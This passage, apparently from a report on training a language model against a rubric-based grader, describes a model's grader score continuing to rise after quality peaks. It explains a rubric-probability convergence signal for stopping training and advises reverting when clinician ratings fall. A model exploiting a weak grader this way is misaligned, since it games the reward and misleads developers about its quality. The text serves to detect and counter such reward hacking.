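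Another signal can show when to stop training without a second grader. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared how probable the model found those answers with and without the rubric. As the model learned the rubric's criteria during training, the two probabilities moved closer together. With the weak grader, they stopped converging within 100 steps of the point where the three frontier models' score peaked. The training grader's score did not indicate that peak. Because the signal depends on the rubric, it can't show what the rubric leaves out.

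If the clinicians' ratings fall while the grader's score rises, the developer should return to the last version of the model that the clinicians rated well. The best notes for revising the rubric are then those on which the clinicians and the grader disagree most, as long as the developer tests the revision on other notes.
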